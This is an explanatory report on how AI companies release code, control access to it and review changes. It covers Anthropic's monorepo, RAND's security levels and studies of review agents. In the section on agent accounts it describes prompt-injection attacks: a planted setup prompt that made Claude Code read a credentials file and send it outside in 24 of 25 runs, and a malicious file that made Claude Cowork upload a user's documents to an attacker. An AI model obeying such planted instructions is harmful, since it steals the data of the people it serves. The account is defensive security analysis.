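# Release practices and continuous oversight of shared code in AI development

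## How code, models and prompts become a running AI system

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant is a software system built around a trained model, and the company behind it changes some part of that system almost every day. Release practices are the company's rules for deciding when a change is ready, putting it into use and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. For a long time, software companies worked in discrete releases, bundling many changes into a named version that they tested and announced as a unit, partly because software was shipped on physical discs. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recounts that Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for two of its coding and office products, began her career in the early 2000s on Visual Studio, which shipped on CD-ROMs "with hard manufacturing deadlines".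 A company that runs software on its own servers can put each small change into use as soon as it is ready, a practice known as continuous release. People disagree about whether checking should then also be continuous or should still be concentrated around a few large releases.

Most of the material that changes sits in a shared codebase, which holds the code that many people and agents in one organisation read and change, along with its full history. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* compares the system that stores this code to a Google Drive for programs, and explains that many technology companies keep everything in a single store called a "monorepo". People now share the monorepo with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, test and submit code changes with some autonomy. Anthropic (2026) reports that the number of changes accepted into its monorepo each day rose from about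 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

### The life of one change

A small correction at Anthropic shows the route a change takes into shared code. A documentation page had confused a customer by implying that a certain access key could retrieve usage data for two types of account. A product manager asked Claude Tag, an AI agent that works in the company's chat channels, whether anyone was already fixing the page. The agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for checks and discussion. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), an automated review found nothing serious enough to block the change, a documentation reviewer approved it, a second automated check approved it under the team's written policy, and the correction was in the codebase that evening.

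Program code makes more stops. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, sets out the route for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

1. The author, human or AI, writes the change on a separate copy of the code. Claude runs the tests there, and another agent, which starts without the first one's working notes, looks over the difference between old code and new.
2. The author opens a pull request, and a battery of automated tests starts. Engineers call this continuous integration, or CI. A failed test blocks the change.
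3. AI reviewers look for bugs, and a separate pass looks for security flaws. An open finding from either also blocks it.
4. A classifier, here a program that sorts changes by risk, determines whether nobody, one person or two people must approve.
5. The change merges: the shared codebase accepts it. Just before that, the tests run once more against the newest version of everyone else's work, because two changes that are harmless apart can break the program together.

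A change seldom moves through these steps without interruption. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists the usual interruptions: a failed test, a review with six comments, or a conflict with a colleague's merged work. The developer must then return to an earlier step, unless an agent fixes the problem.

A build step packages merged code, which is only text, into a program that computers can run. Deployment then installs that program on the machines or in the apps where it runs. The Claude Code team usually keeps new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on for chosen users, and Anthropic's employees get it first. If a fault appears later, the team can turn the flag off or perform a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version.

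### Four things that alter behaviour

The AI system a user encounters on a given day depends on code, model weights, system prompts, settings, and safety filters. A company can change any one of these without changing the others. Normally, only the weights have a version name that the public knows.

The two relevant kinds of code are application code and training code. Application code passes the user's message to the model, lets the model use tools such as web search, and displays the answer. Training code prepares data and trains the next model, so a mistake in it may not affect the current product but may considerably affect a later one. Programs that users install have build numbers, though few people read them. Code that runs on a company's servers usually has no version number visible to users.

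A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. The terms "Claude Opus 5.5" and "Gemini 4 Argon" each name a set of weights, or at least a product built around one.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the company places ahead of the user's message. In October 2026 Anthropic added two sentences to the prompt that Claude Code uses with Opus 5.5, telling the model not to recreate specific existing video games. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that a user of X noticed the refusals, which by his account had begun around 27 October, and that Anthropic confirmed the change on 30 October. The model's name did not change, so somebody who tested "Opus 5.5" in Claude Code on 20 October and again on 31 October was testing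 two different systems for this kind of request.

Settings include how long the model may reason, which tools it may call and which users have a flag switched on. Safety filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests or answers and block some of them. Lowering the score at which a filter blocks a request can produce thousands of new refusals without any change to the model.

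Prompts and flags are easy to underrate. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the Claude Code team's account, a change to the team's system prompt needs one human approval, while low-risk changes to documentation need none. The summary also reports that the team can switch off a flag without deploying anything, which is very useful in an emergency. But behaviour can then change without any new code going out, and a log of deployments alone would miss that change.

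### Merged, deployed, released

Outsiders tend to confuse several separate events. Merging adds a change to the shared codebase, and deployment puts it into a running system. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release, when people outside the company get access. Any two of these events can be months apart, and some changes are merged but never deployed.

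With thousands of changes merging in parallel, Anthropic found that it could no longer make every change to its monorepo wait in one queue. It now concentrates on automated tests that run after merging and before deployment, as @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* explains. A faulty merge in the monorepo is therefore tolerable as long as the later tests catch it. Claude Code has its own, smaller repository, which still uses a queue. The number of merges in the monorepo is a poor measure of changes to the product, since the monorepo also holds research code and internal tools that customers never run.

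Internal deployment gets less public attention than release, though a model can do consequential work at that stage. The engineers who built Anthropic's new source control system had an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview rewrite the component that imports the company's old code history. @IT reports that the new version used a twentieth of the memory and ran four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of code output per person that marks the start of "internal access" to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

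Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, added model release dates to Anthropic's chart of daily merges. The chart has nine release dates between January and early September 2026, a period when merges rose from around 1,000 on a January weekday to a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. That peak suggests that the company's figure of "over 30,000 per day" describes its busiest days, not a monthly average. Willison guesses that stronger models drove much of the growth, but he notes that he marked the public release dates, not the dates when employees got the models, so the chart cannot show whether he is right.

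### Why code flows and models come in batches

An engineer can change twenty lines of code, learn within minutes or hours whether the tests still pass, and later remove only those lines. A model's weights cannot be edited this way because training adjusts them together. In a training run, many chips process a body of data, often for weeks or months, and no particular sentence in the data corresponds to a number that someone could correct. If two researchers each find an improvement to the training method, they cannot merge the improvements into a finished model as they would merge two edits to a program, so both go into the recipe for a later run. Large runs also tie up expensive machines, which is reason enough to start few of them.

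Training code can change daily, but it produces models one at a time. Many merged changes take effect together when a run starts, and nobody sees their combined result until there are weights to test.

The distinction between releasing a model and updating the software around it is not always sharp. A training run produces usable snapshots along the way, and a company can train a finished model for a few more days on new examples and put the result into service under a new name or the old one. Each version is still a distinct set of weights that testers can hold fixed and examine as a whole. Small changes to code, prompts and filters arrive continuously, without a natural point for review, so someone has to decide when to pause and examine the system.

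### Oversight, accountability and safety

Oversight, accountability and safety are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Oversight here means that people can know what is changing and step in while it still matters. It is continuous when checks run while code and systems are changing, without waiting for a release. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for a change. Safety means that the system does not cause harm.

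A practice can improve safety while weakening oversight, as the Claude Code team's reviews illustrate. The team moved most of the reading of code from people to machines. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. If these figures, which are the company's own, are accurate, a smaller share of merged changes are bad, which improves everyday safety. Part of this gain came from giving up some oversight. Wang acknowledges that code review spreads an understanding of the code across the team as well as catching faults, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

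Reduced understanding of the code may also weaken the evidence for the gain. A team reverses a change only when somebody notices a fault, and people who understand less of the code presumably notice fewer faults. An unnoticed fault, such as a slight shift in what the model refuses or a security hole, does not affect the reversal rate.

Accountability can also conflict with safety. If a company requires two named managers to sign every change to a safety filter, it will always know who approved each change, but a broken filter will keep running overnight if one of them is asleep and can't sign the fix.

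### How much of the code AI writes

The case for rethinking these practices rests largely on the volume of code, which companies tend to express as the share that AI writes. All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls this conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no human typed either. The company's leaders had been quoting 90 percent or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

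Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its stock market flotation, gives the latest figure, which is that Claude made more than 90 percent of "contributions" to the company's codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) observes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which might be a line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

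Rai, citing the amended filing in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was 8 times for the "typical" engineer, and the company conceded that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 is probably partly real, given the growth in merges, but part of it may come from comparing a typical engineer with an average, which a few very heavy users of agents can raise.

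According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. By October, he was calling the figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, in an interview covered by Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He instead cited a 30 percent increase in changelists, Google's term for submitted changes, and a one-third drop in rollbacks in the four weeks after the launch of the Gemini 4 Argon model. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* rightly cautions that a before-and-after comparison over four weeks cannot isolate the effect of AI or show that the improvement will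 last.

In July, Claude Tag alone was landing 65 percent of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes, counted by pull requests rather than lines, according to Willison's (2026) account of a public conversation with two team members. None of these shares measures how many changes a person read before they were merged, or how many could alter what a model does, and those numbers would be more useful for oversight.

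### An invented company

Real companies publish so little of this information that the worked examples here use an invented company, Wexcombe. It has 500 engineers and runs a chatbot that handles one million user conversations a day. Before Wexcombe adopts coding agents, its engineers merge 200 code changes a day, or two per engineer in a five-day week. With agents, the total rises to 400 a day, while the number of engineers and the number of conversations stay the same.

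On its busiest days, Anthropic merges about 75 times as many changes as Wexcombe, but Wexcombe's changes still reach a great many people. A fault that spoils one conversation in 10,000 spoils 100 a day, and a tester who tries 1,000 conversations before deployment has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it.

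## Deciding who can read and change the code

Before an engineer or an agent can propose a change, the company has to set up access control, the rules that software enforces on who or what may read, change or run something. Access control is a simple form of continuous oversight because the software checks every request, whether or not a release is near. But people write the rules only occasionally, so a contractor who was rightly given access to the training code in March may still have it in October, after leaving the company.

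### Listing the assets and separating the rights

Deciding who gets access starts with an inventory, which should include code, weights, system prompts, settings and safety filters. It should also include things that are easier to forget, such as records of users' conversations, the keys one program uses to log in to another, and the machines that build and publish releases. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways to steal an AI company's technical know-how, including finding an additional, less secure copy of it.

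For each asset the company then decides who may read it, who may change it, who may approve a change and who may run it. A single yes-or-no permission would lump these rights together and give people more than they need. The users behind Wexcombe's million daily conversations all run its model, for example, and none of them can copy the weights. An outside evaluator may likewise need to run a model without reading the code around it. Wexcombe might settle on these rights:

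| Asset | Read | Change | Approve | Run or put into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | All engineers | Any engineer or agent, by pull request | The team that owns it | Deployment system, after tests |
| System prompt | All engineers | Product team | One of 20 named owners | Deployment system, after tests |
| Safety filter | Filter team and safety reviewers | Filter team | One of 20 named owners | Deployment system, after tests |
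| Model weights | Nobody by default | Training jobs only | Two people, one of them an owner | Machines that serve the chatbot |

Changes to the system prompt go through stricter approval than changes to application code, even though the prompt is only a few pages of plain text, because one edit affects every conversation at once. xAI found this in 2025, when someone made unauthorised changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok.

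Engineers fill in such a table by the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its work requires. Access should also expire. If 50 Wexcombe engineers change teams each year and keep their old rights, up to 150 people could hold access they no longer use after three years. A thief who stole one of their passwords would get the access of two jobs. For companies that want to resist criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe administrative powers that are granted for a stated reason, end automatically after a set period and leave a record of their use. Administrators do their routine work from an ordinary account and switch to the powerful one only for tasks that need it.

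Restricting access means that people sometimes have to wait for it. An engineer who finds at four o'clock that she cannot open a file may lose the rest of the afternoon, and a manager who hears that complaint often enough will be tempted to give the whole team access to everything.

### One readable codebase or many compartments

Deciding how many people can read the code is harder, and Google chose early to give its engineers broad access. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, which the company's engineers published in 2016, describes a repository of about a billion files that 95 percent of Google's developers used. Every full-time engineer could see over 99 percent of the files. Google could restrict access to the rest, which included important configuration files and business-critical algorithms.

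The code was open to read, but each directory had owners who decided whether to accept changes to its files. The system also logged reads and writes, so if someone committed sensitive data by accident, administrators could delete the file and check whether anyone had opened it first.

The main argument for letting many engineers read the code is reuse. A team can directly use what another team has built, and an engineer who updates a shared library can correct all the programs that depend on it in the same change. Broad read access also lets more people notice problems. When Google's compiler team, which maintains the tools that turn source code into programs, learned of a software error, it could search the entire repository for other instances and fix those too. Colleagues from other teams probably also catch faults that the code's owners no longer notice, but the Google engineers don't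 report how many. Their firmest figures are for efficiency. Central tuning cut the processor time that Java programs spent clearing memory by more than half.

Openness also led engineers to rely on the inner workings of other teams' code, which made that code hard to change later. In 2011 Google began to make new interfaces private by default. Its engineers also warn that a single repository would not work well where large parts of the code are private or hidden from other groups.

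Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can therefore save an AI developer's rival a great deal of money, and some methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them in one place as it can with model weights. The RAND team's main solution is to divide information into compartments, each with its own access list, and to control what passes between them.

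The team sets out five cumulative levels of protection, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last, and follows one request through all of them. The request comes from a researcher who selects training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on the data. The recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing.

- At level 1, which should stop amateurs, the company encrypts its communications and checks log-ins, but any employee can open the recipe. One stolen account is enough to take it.
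- Level 2 is for professional attackers who take easy opportunities. The researcher cannot open the recipe, and its team sends her a summary of what she needs. Managers and custom maintain the boundary.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Compartments now have code names, lists of members and software that enforces the lists. The summary travels through a logged channel, and an alert goes off because these two groups have never exchanged anything before.
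- At level 4, for most operations by leading state agencies, two members of the recipe's compartment must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the researcher's copy carries a mark that would identify her if it leaked.
- Level 5 is for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researcher does not know who works on the recipe. Its team works in a separate, shielded building, and two people hand over the summary on a removable drive.

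The RAND team judged that levels 1 and 2 would impose little burden, level 3 would noticeably constrain daily work, and levels 4 and 5 would reshape a company. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, drawn from eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Only one participant was listed as having expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge attackers than how much the measures would slow research. The experts who wanted strict measures and those who stressed the burden did not dispute each other's points, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified that burden.

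Compartments also weaken oversight, which a security panel might easily overlook. At level 5, nobody may have access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, though the RAND team concedes that researchers often need to combine ideas from several. Safety reviewers need to do the same, because a training method and a data source may each look harmless to the people who can see them but be harmful together, and nobody can see both.

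For most code, though, the two approaches are compatible. Google restricted only a small part of its files, and the RAND measures are meant for unusually valuable techniques, not ordinary code such as a chat interface. Wexcombe could let all its engineers read application code, put training recipes in compartments, and give a few safety reviewers logged read access to every compartment. This would fall short of level 5, and a company expecting a determined attack by a major state would have to decide which risk concerned it more.

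### The Claude Code source exposure

Limits on who can read source code fail if a public release exposes it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry where developers download software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program users receive to the code that engineers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the source map gave anyone access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the release process had a few manual steps and the team had done one of them incorrectly (Business Standard, *Claude Code leak*, 2026).

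The build process must be able to read everything that goes into a release, and publishing the package lets anyone read its contents, so nobody needed to steal a password. Tighter limits on which employees could open the files would have made no difference, but blocking unexpected file types just before publication probably would have helped.

The company could not reverse the disclosure either. GitHub, a site where developers share code, removed thousands of copies at Anthropic's request, but Anthropic later acknowledged that its requests had affected more projects than it intended and scaled them back. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that taking down the original does not stop copies that have already spread. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that, within hours, one developer used an AI tool to rebuild the program's core architecture in another programming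 language. A team cannot take back code that strangers have already read, whereas it can often undo a faulty change to a running product in minutes.

Shrivastava reports that this was the second exposure of Claude Code's source in about a year. Anthropic responded by improving its release automation. That should help with forgotten steps, but an automated process with a wrong setting will repeat the mistake in every release until someone checks it.

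### Requiring a second person

A company can also forbid anyone to take a sensitive action alone. Under multi-party authorisation, such an action needs the approval of at least one person besides the one who asks for it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended the practice for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models, and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Applied to a Wexcombe engineer who wants to copy model weights to a new group of machines, the procedure runs as follows:

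1. She starts with no access, because nobody holds standing access to the critical systems.
2. She asks a coworker for access and gives a business reason.
3. The coworker examines the reason and agrees or refuses.
4. If the coworker agrees, the system lets her in for a limited time and then shuts her out again.

In July 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was "implementing" two-party control, and argued that even small AI companies could do so. That statement described work in progress and is now more than three years old. The Claude Code team now merges some changes without any human approval. The two policies can coexist, since two-party control concerns access to running systems and the merge policy concerns additions to the code. But an engineer who cannot log in to a server alone may still be able to affect it through merged code that the deployment system installs there, so a two-person rule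 protects the server only if it covers every route to it.

Requiring a second person's approval also depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of the permission prompts Claude Code used to show before each risky step, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so 93 percent is not an error rate. Still, an attacker with one stolen account could file a request at a busy time and hope that a tired colleague approves it.

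The second person needed to approve a change may be asleep at night. Companies can provide an emergency procedure, often called break-glass access, that lets one authorised person act without approval. At Wexcombe, the engineer on call might be given an hour's access, limited to restoring a broken safety filter to its last approved version. The system would alert all 20 owners as soon as she used it and record each command, and two owners would review the record the next day. Someone who stole her account could at worst restore a version the company had once accepted.

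Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow similar temporary powers at level 3, with a record of their use. At level 5 they allow no exceptions to the strict constraints, even when systems are down. That may suit a store of secret techniques, but it is a poor rule for a safety filter that handles a million conversations a day.

### Accounts for agents

Automated systems have long had permission to change code. On a typical workday in the mid-2010s, Google's engineers made about 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. Those systems did predictable things, and the tool that split large clean-ups into small pieces still sent each piece to the code's owners for review. But a coding agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can predict everything it will do with the same permission.

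Agents' access has nonetheless grown quickly. In a 2026 post, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. The company reasons that agents' work is too valuable to forgo and that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, even though the damage one failure could do keeps growing. To show that failures are less likely, it cites test results, including one test of hidden malicious instructions in which attackers succeeded in about 0.1 percent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 and in 5 to 6 percent of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. Anthropic does not give a failure rate for the agents it uses internally.

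The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it inherit the permissions of the user who started it, so that it can't do anything the user couldn't. But the agent then gets all of the user's permissions for a task that may need only a few, its actions are logged under the user's name even when the user didn't choose them, and the company can't cut off the agent without cutting off the user too. Giving the agent a separate identity solves these problems. In Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the sealed environment where code runs and issues a narrower pass for each session, which it can cancel without affecting the user's account. Anthropic has not decided which approach to use for agents that work across many systems, and thinks the answer may be a blend of the two.

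Giving an agent its own account creates a new risk for compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to people without the right to see it. If Wexcombe's agent can read the safety filter, an engineer outside the filter team can ask it how the filter works. One possible compromise is to allow the agent only actions that both its own account and the requester's account permit.

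Reading is also usually more dangerous for agents than for people, because an agent may follow instructions in the text it reads. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud-service credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards didn't flag the instructions because they came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the theft. Staff later shared the prompt in the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents also read the chat.

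Such limits have to be precise. Claude Cowork's network rules had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. A third party reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. Anthropic had treated its list of permitted addresses as a list of safe destinations. It now applies least privilege to the network by treating each entry as permission for everything that anyone can do at that address.

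### What a second approver is worth

Suppose that Wexcombe has no two-person rule, so any one of its 500 engineers can switch off the safety filter alone. Suppose also that each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised, through a stolen password or a bribe. The chance that all 500 stay safe for the year is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 39 percent.

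If any two engineers must agree, an attacker needs two of them to be compromised. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 500 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or about 30 percent. Subtracting that and the 61 percent chance that none are compromised leaves about a 9 percent chance that at least two are.

Now suppose that one of the two signers must be among 20 named owners. The chance that at least one owner is compromised is about 2 percent, and the chance that somebody else is compromised as well is about 38 percent, so the chance of both is about 0.8 percent. In proportion, naming the owners cuts the risk more than adding the second signature did. It also tells attackers whom to target. If that raised each owner's chance of compromise to 1 percent, the risk would rise back to about 8 percent.

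These results overstate the danger because two compromised people may serve different attackers or be compromised at different times. They also understate it, because they are based on the assumption that an honest approver always refuses a bad request. The most important assumption behind them is independence, meaning that one person's compromise makes nobody else's more likely.

That assumption fails when engineers share tools. In December 2022 attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and extracted data from the systems that installed it. If Wexcombe's engineers all use one tool, and that tool has a 1 percent yearly chance of a fault that exposes all their accounts at once, the risk under the single-person rule rises only from 39 to 40 percent. Under the strictest rule it more than doubles, from 0.8 to about 1.8 percent,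 and the tool accounts for most of that risk. From level 3 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures include auditing outside components and staying on versions that the company has vetted. At level 5 the company also uses different suppliers for its most sensitive compartments, so that one compromised supplier is less likely to expose them all.

Identical agents are a worse case. If a prompt fools each of two copies of a model 96 percent of the time, as happened with Claude in the February exercise, it will fool both at least 92 percent of the time. That exercise did not test an agent as an approver, and a reviewing agent with different instructions might do better. Until someone measures the difference, Wexcombe should count two agents that run the same model as one approver and keep a person as the other.

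## Reviewing changes before they enter the shared code

An engineer or agent with the right to propose a change may still propose a bad one, so companies check changes before merging them. They rely mainly on automated tests and on code review, in which somebody other than the author reads the pull request. Reviewers used to keep up with new changes because writing code usually took longer than reading it. Coding agents write code faster than people can read it, so a company that adopts them must either let changes wait for review or accept that people will read fewer of them.

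### What tests, people and review agents find

An automated test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with what the test's author expected. A computer can run thousands of tests on every change, so tests are very good at catching changes that break something that used to work. But they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If Wexcombe tests its safety filter only on 500 dangerous requests, a change that makes the filter also block harmless questions about medicine will pass every test. And when a coding agent writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

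A human reviewer can notice that a change solves the wrong problem, or that the next engineer will struggle to understand it. But people skim when they are tired and find it hard to keep track of code in other files. Automated review by an AI model costs little enough to run on every change and can find faults that no test covers.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how well review agents find bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects and chose 1,000 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Reviewers had spotted half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half came to light later. The researchers gave each original pull request to a review agent, with a copy of the project as it then stood, without saying that it contained a bug. The agent succeeded if the bug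 was among its five top-ranked findings.

The best of the ten models compared, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, or 71.9 percent overall. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7 percent. An Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

The paper also reports that human reviewers alone caught 50 percent of the bugs and that people and the best agent together caught 82.1 percent, but both figures are easy to misread. Half of the bugs were included in the collection because a reviewer had caught them and half because no reviewer had, so the human figure is necessarily 50 percent. The best agent found 64.2 percent of the bugs that reviewers had missed, which is more informative than either figure. Adding those bugs to the half that reviewers caught gives the combined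 82.1 percent. The collection does not include bugs that nobody has ever found.

People and agents also tend to find different things. Human reviewers did relatively better on faults that make code hard to maintain, and relatively worse on severe bugs and bugs that make a program unreliable. Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed program code with tests and settings. Agents' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when they needed to know the wider project to recognise it. Their odds were about half as high when reviewing bug fixes as when reviewing new features. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a fix concentrates on whether it works and gives less attention to what else it breaks.

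These weaknesses matter more inside companies. On 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source set. An AI company's monorepo probably resembles the private repositories more than the open-source ones. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of the Copilot software they used to run the models. However, they published results that show the product's limits.

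The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. At Wexcombe's 400 changes a day, Opus 5 would produce roughly 2,500 findings, some valuable and some a waste of time. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The catch rate of a person who reads an AI review therefore can't be calculated by adding the person's rate to the AI's.

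Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. All of these bugs had escaped the company's checks at the time, so they were presumably harder to find than ordinary ones, and catching a third of them is a worthwhile gain.

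But Anthropic ran the test on its own product and did not publish the number of bugs or the rate of false alarms. The missing false-alarm rate is the more serious omission, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. The test also did not show whether engineers would have acted on each warning. Even if Anthropic's figure is right, about two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached users.

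### One company's reviewers under pressure

The best evidence on how human review changes as agents spread comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized company that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

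Developers started using AI in different months, which let the researchers separate the effect of the tools from other influences on output. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a new target or the end of the holidays raised everyone's output by 10 percent, that 10 percent cancels out. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it, since developers chose when to start.

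Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use, to roughly one and a half times the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, and one of those estimates could be due to chance. The simple average, which also includes company-wide trends, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer a month.

Because there were also more developers, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

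| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These are before-and-after figures for the whole company. The staggered comparison used for developers' output can't be applied to them in the same way, so some other change at the company may have contributed. Still, the timing fits a shortage of reviewers. Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with a written comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. Some of the extra silent approvals may have followed a careful reading of a change that needed no comment, but probably not all of them did.

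Overall waiting times at the company came down because fewer changes received a commented review, not because careful review got faster. Before volume took off, nine in ten of the changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

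People gave AI-written changes no less attention than other changes. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. By then the label covered about 90 percent of pull requests, so the decline in human reading affected the company's code as a whole.

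### What flat reversal rates show about safety

A third of the company's changes merged without a second person reading them, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and the share for individual developers did not rise after they adopted AI. The researchers also checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week of merging a change. Bug fixes were more common after AI-written changes than after other changes, but so were new features. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which is well within chance.

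This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the lost human reviews had been catching large numbers of obvious faults, some would have surfaced within ten months of the target being set. It is much weaker evidence that the code is as safe as before, partly because a team reverses only the faults it notices.

One reason is that the rate is a share of a growing total. If Wexcombe reverses 2 percent of its changes, it reverses four a day when it merges 200 a day and eight when it merges 400. The reversal rate stays flat, but users encounter twice as many faults serious enough to require a reversal.

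Agents also make it easier to repair a fault than to reverse the change that caused it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced, because they did not have access to the company's list of reported bugs. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which may have made fixes easier to count. If some of the extra fixes repaired recent AI-written code, the reversal rate does not include them.

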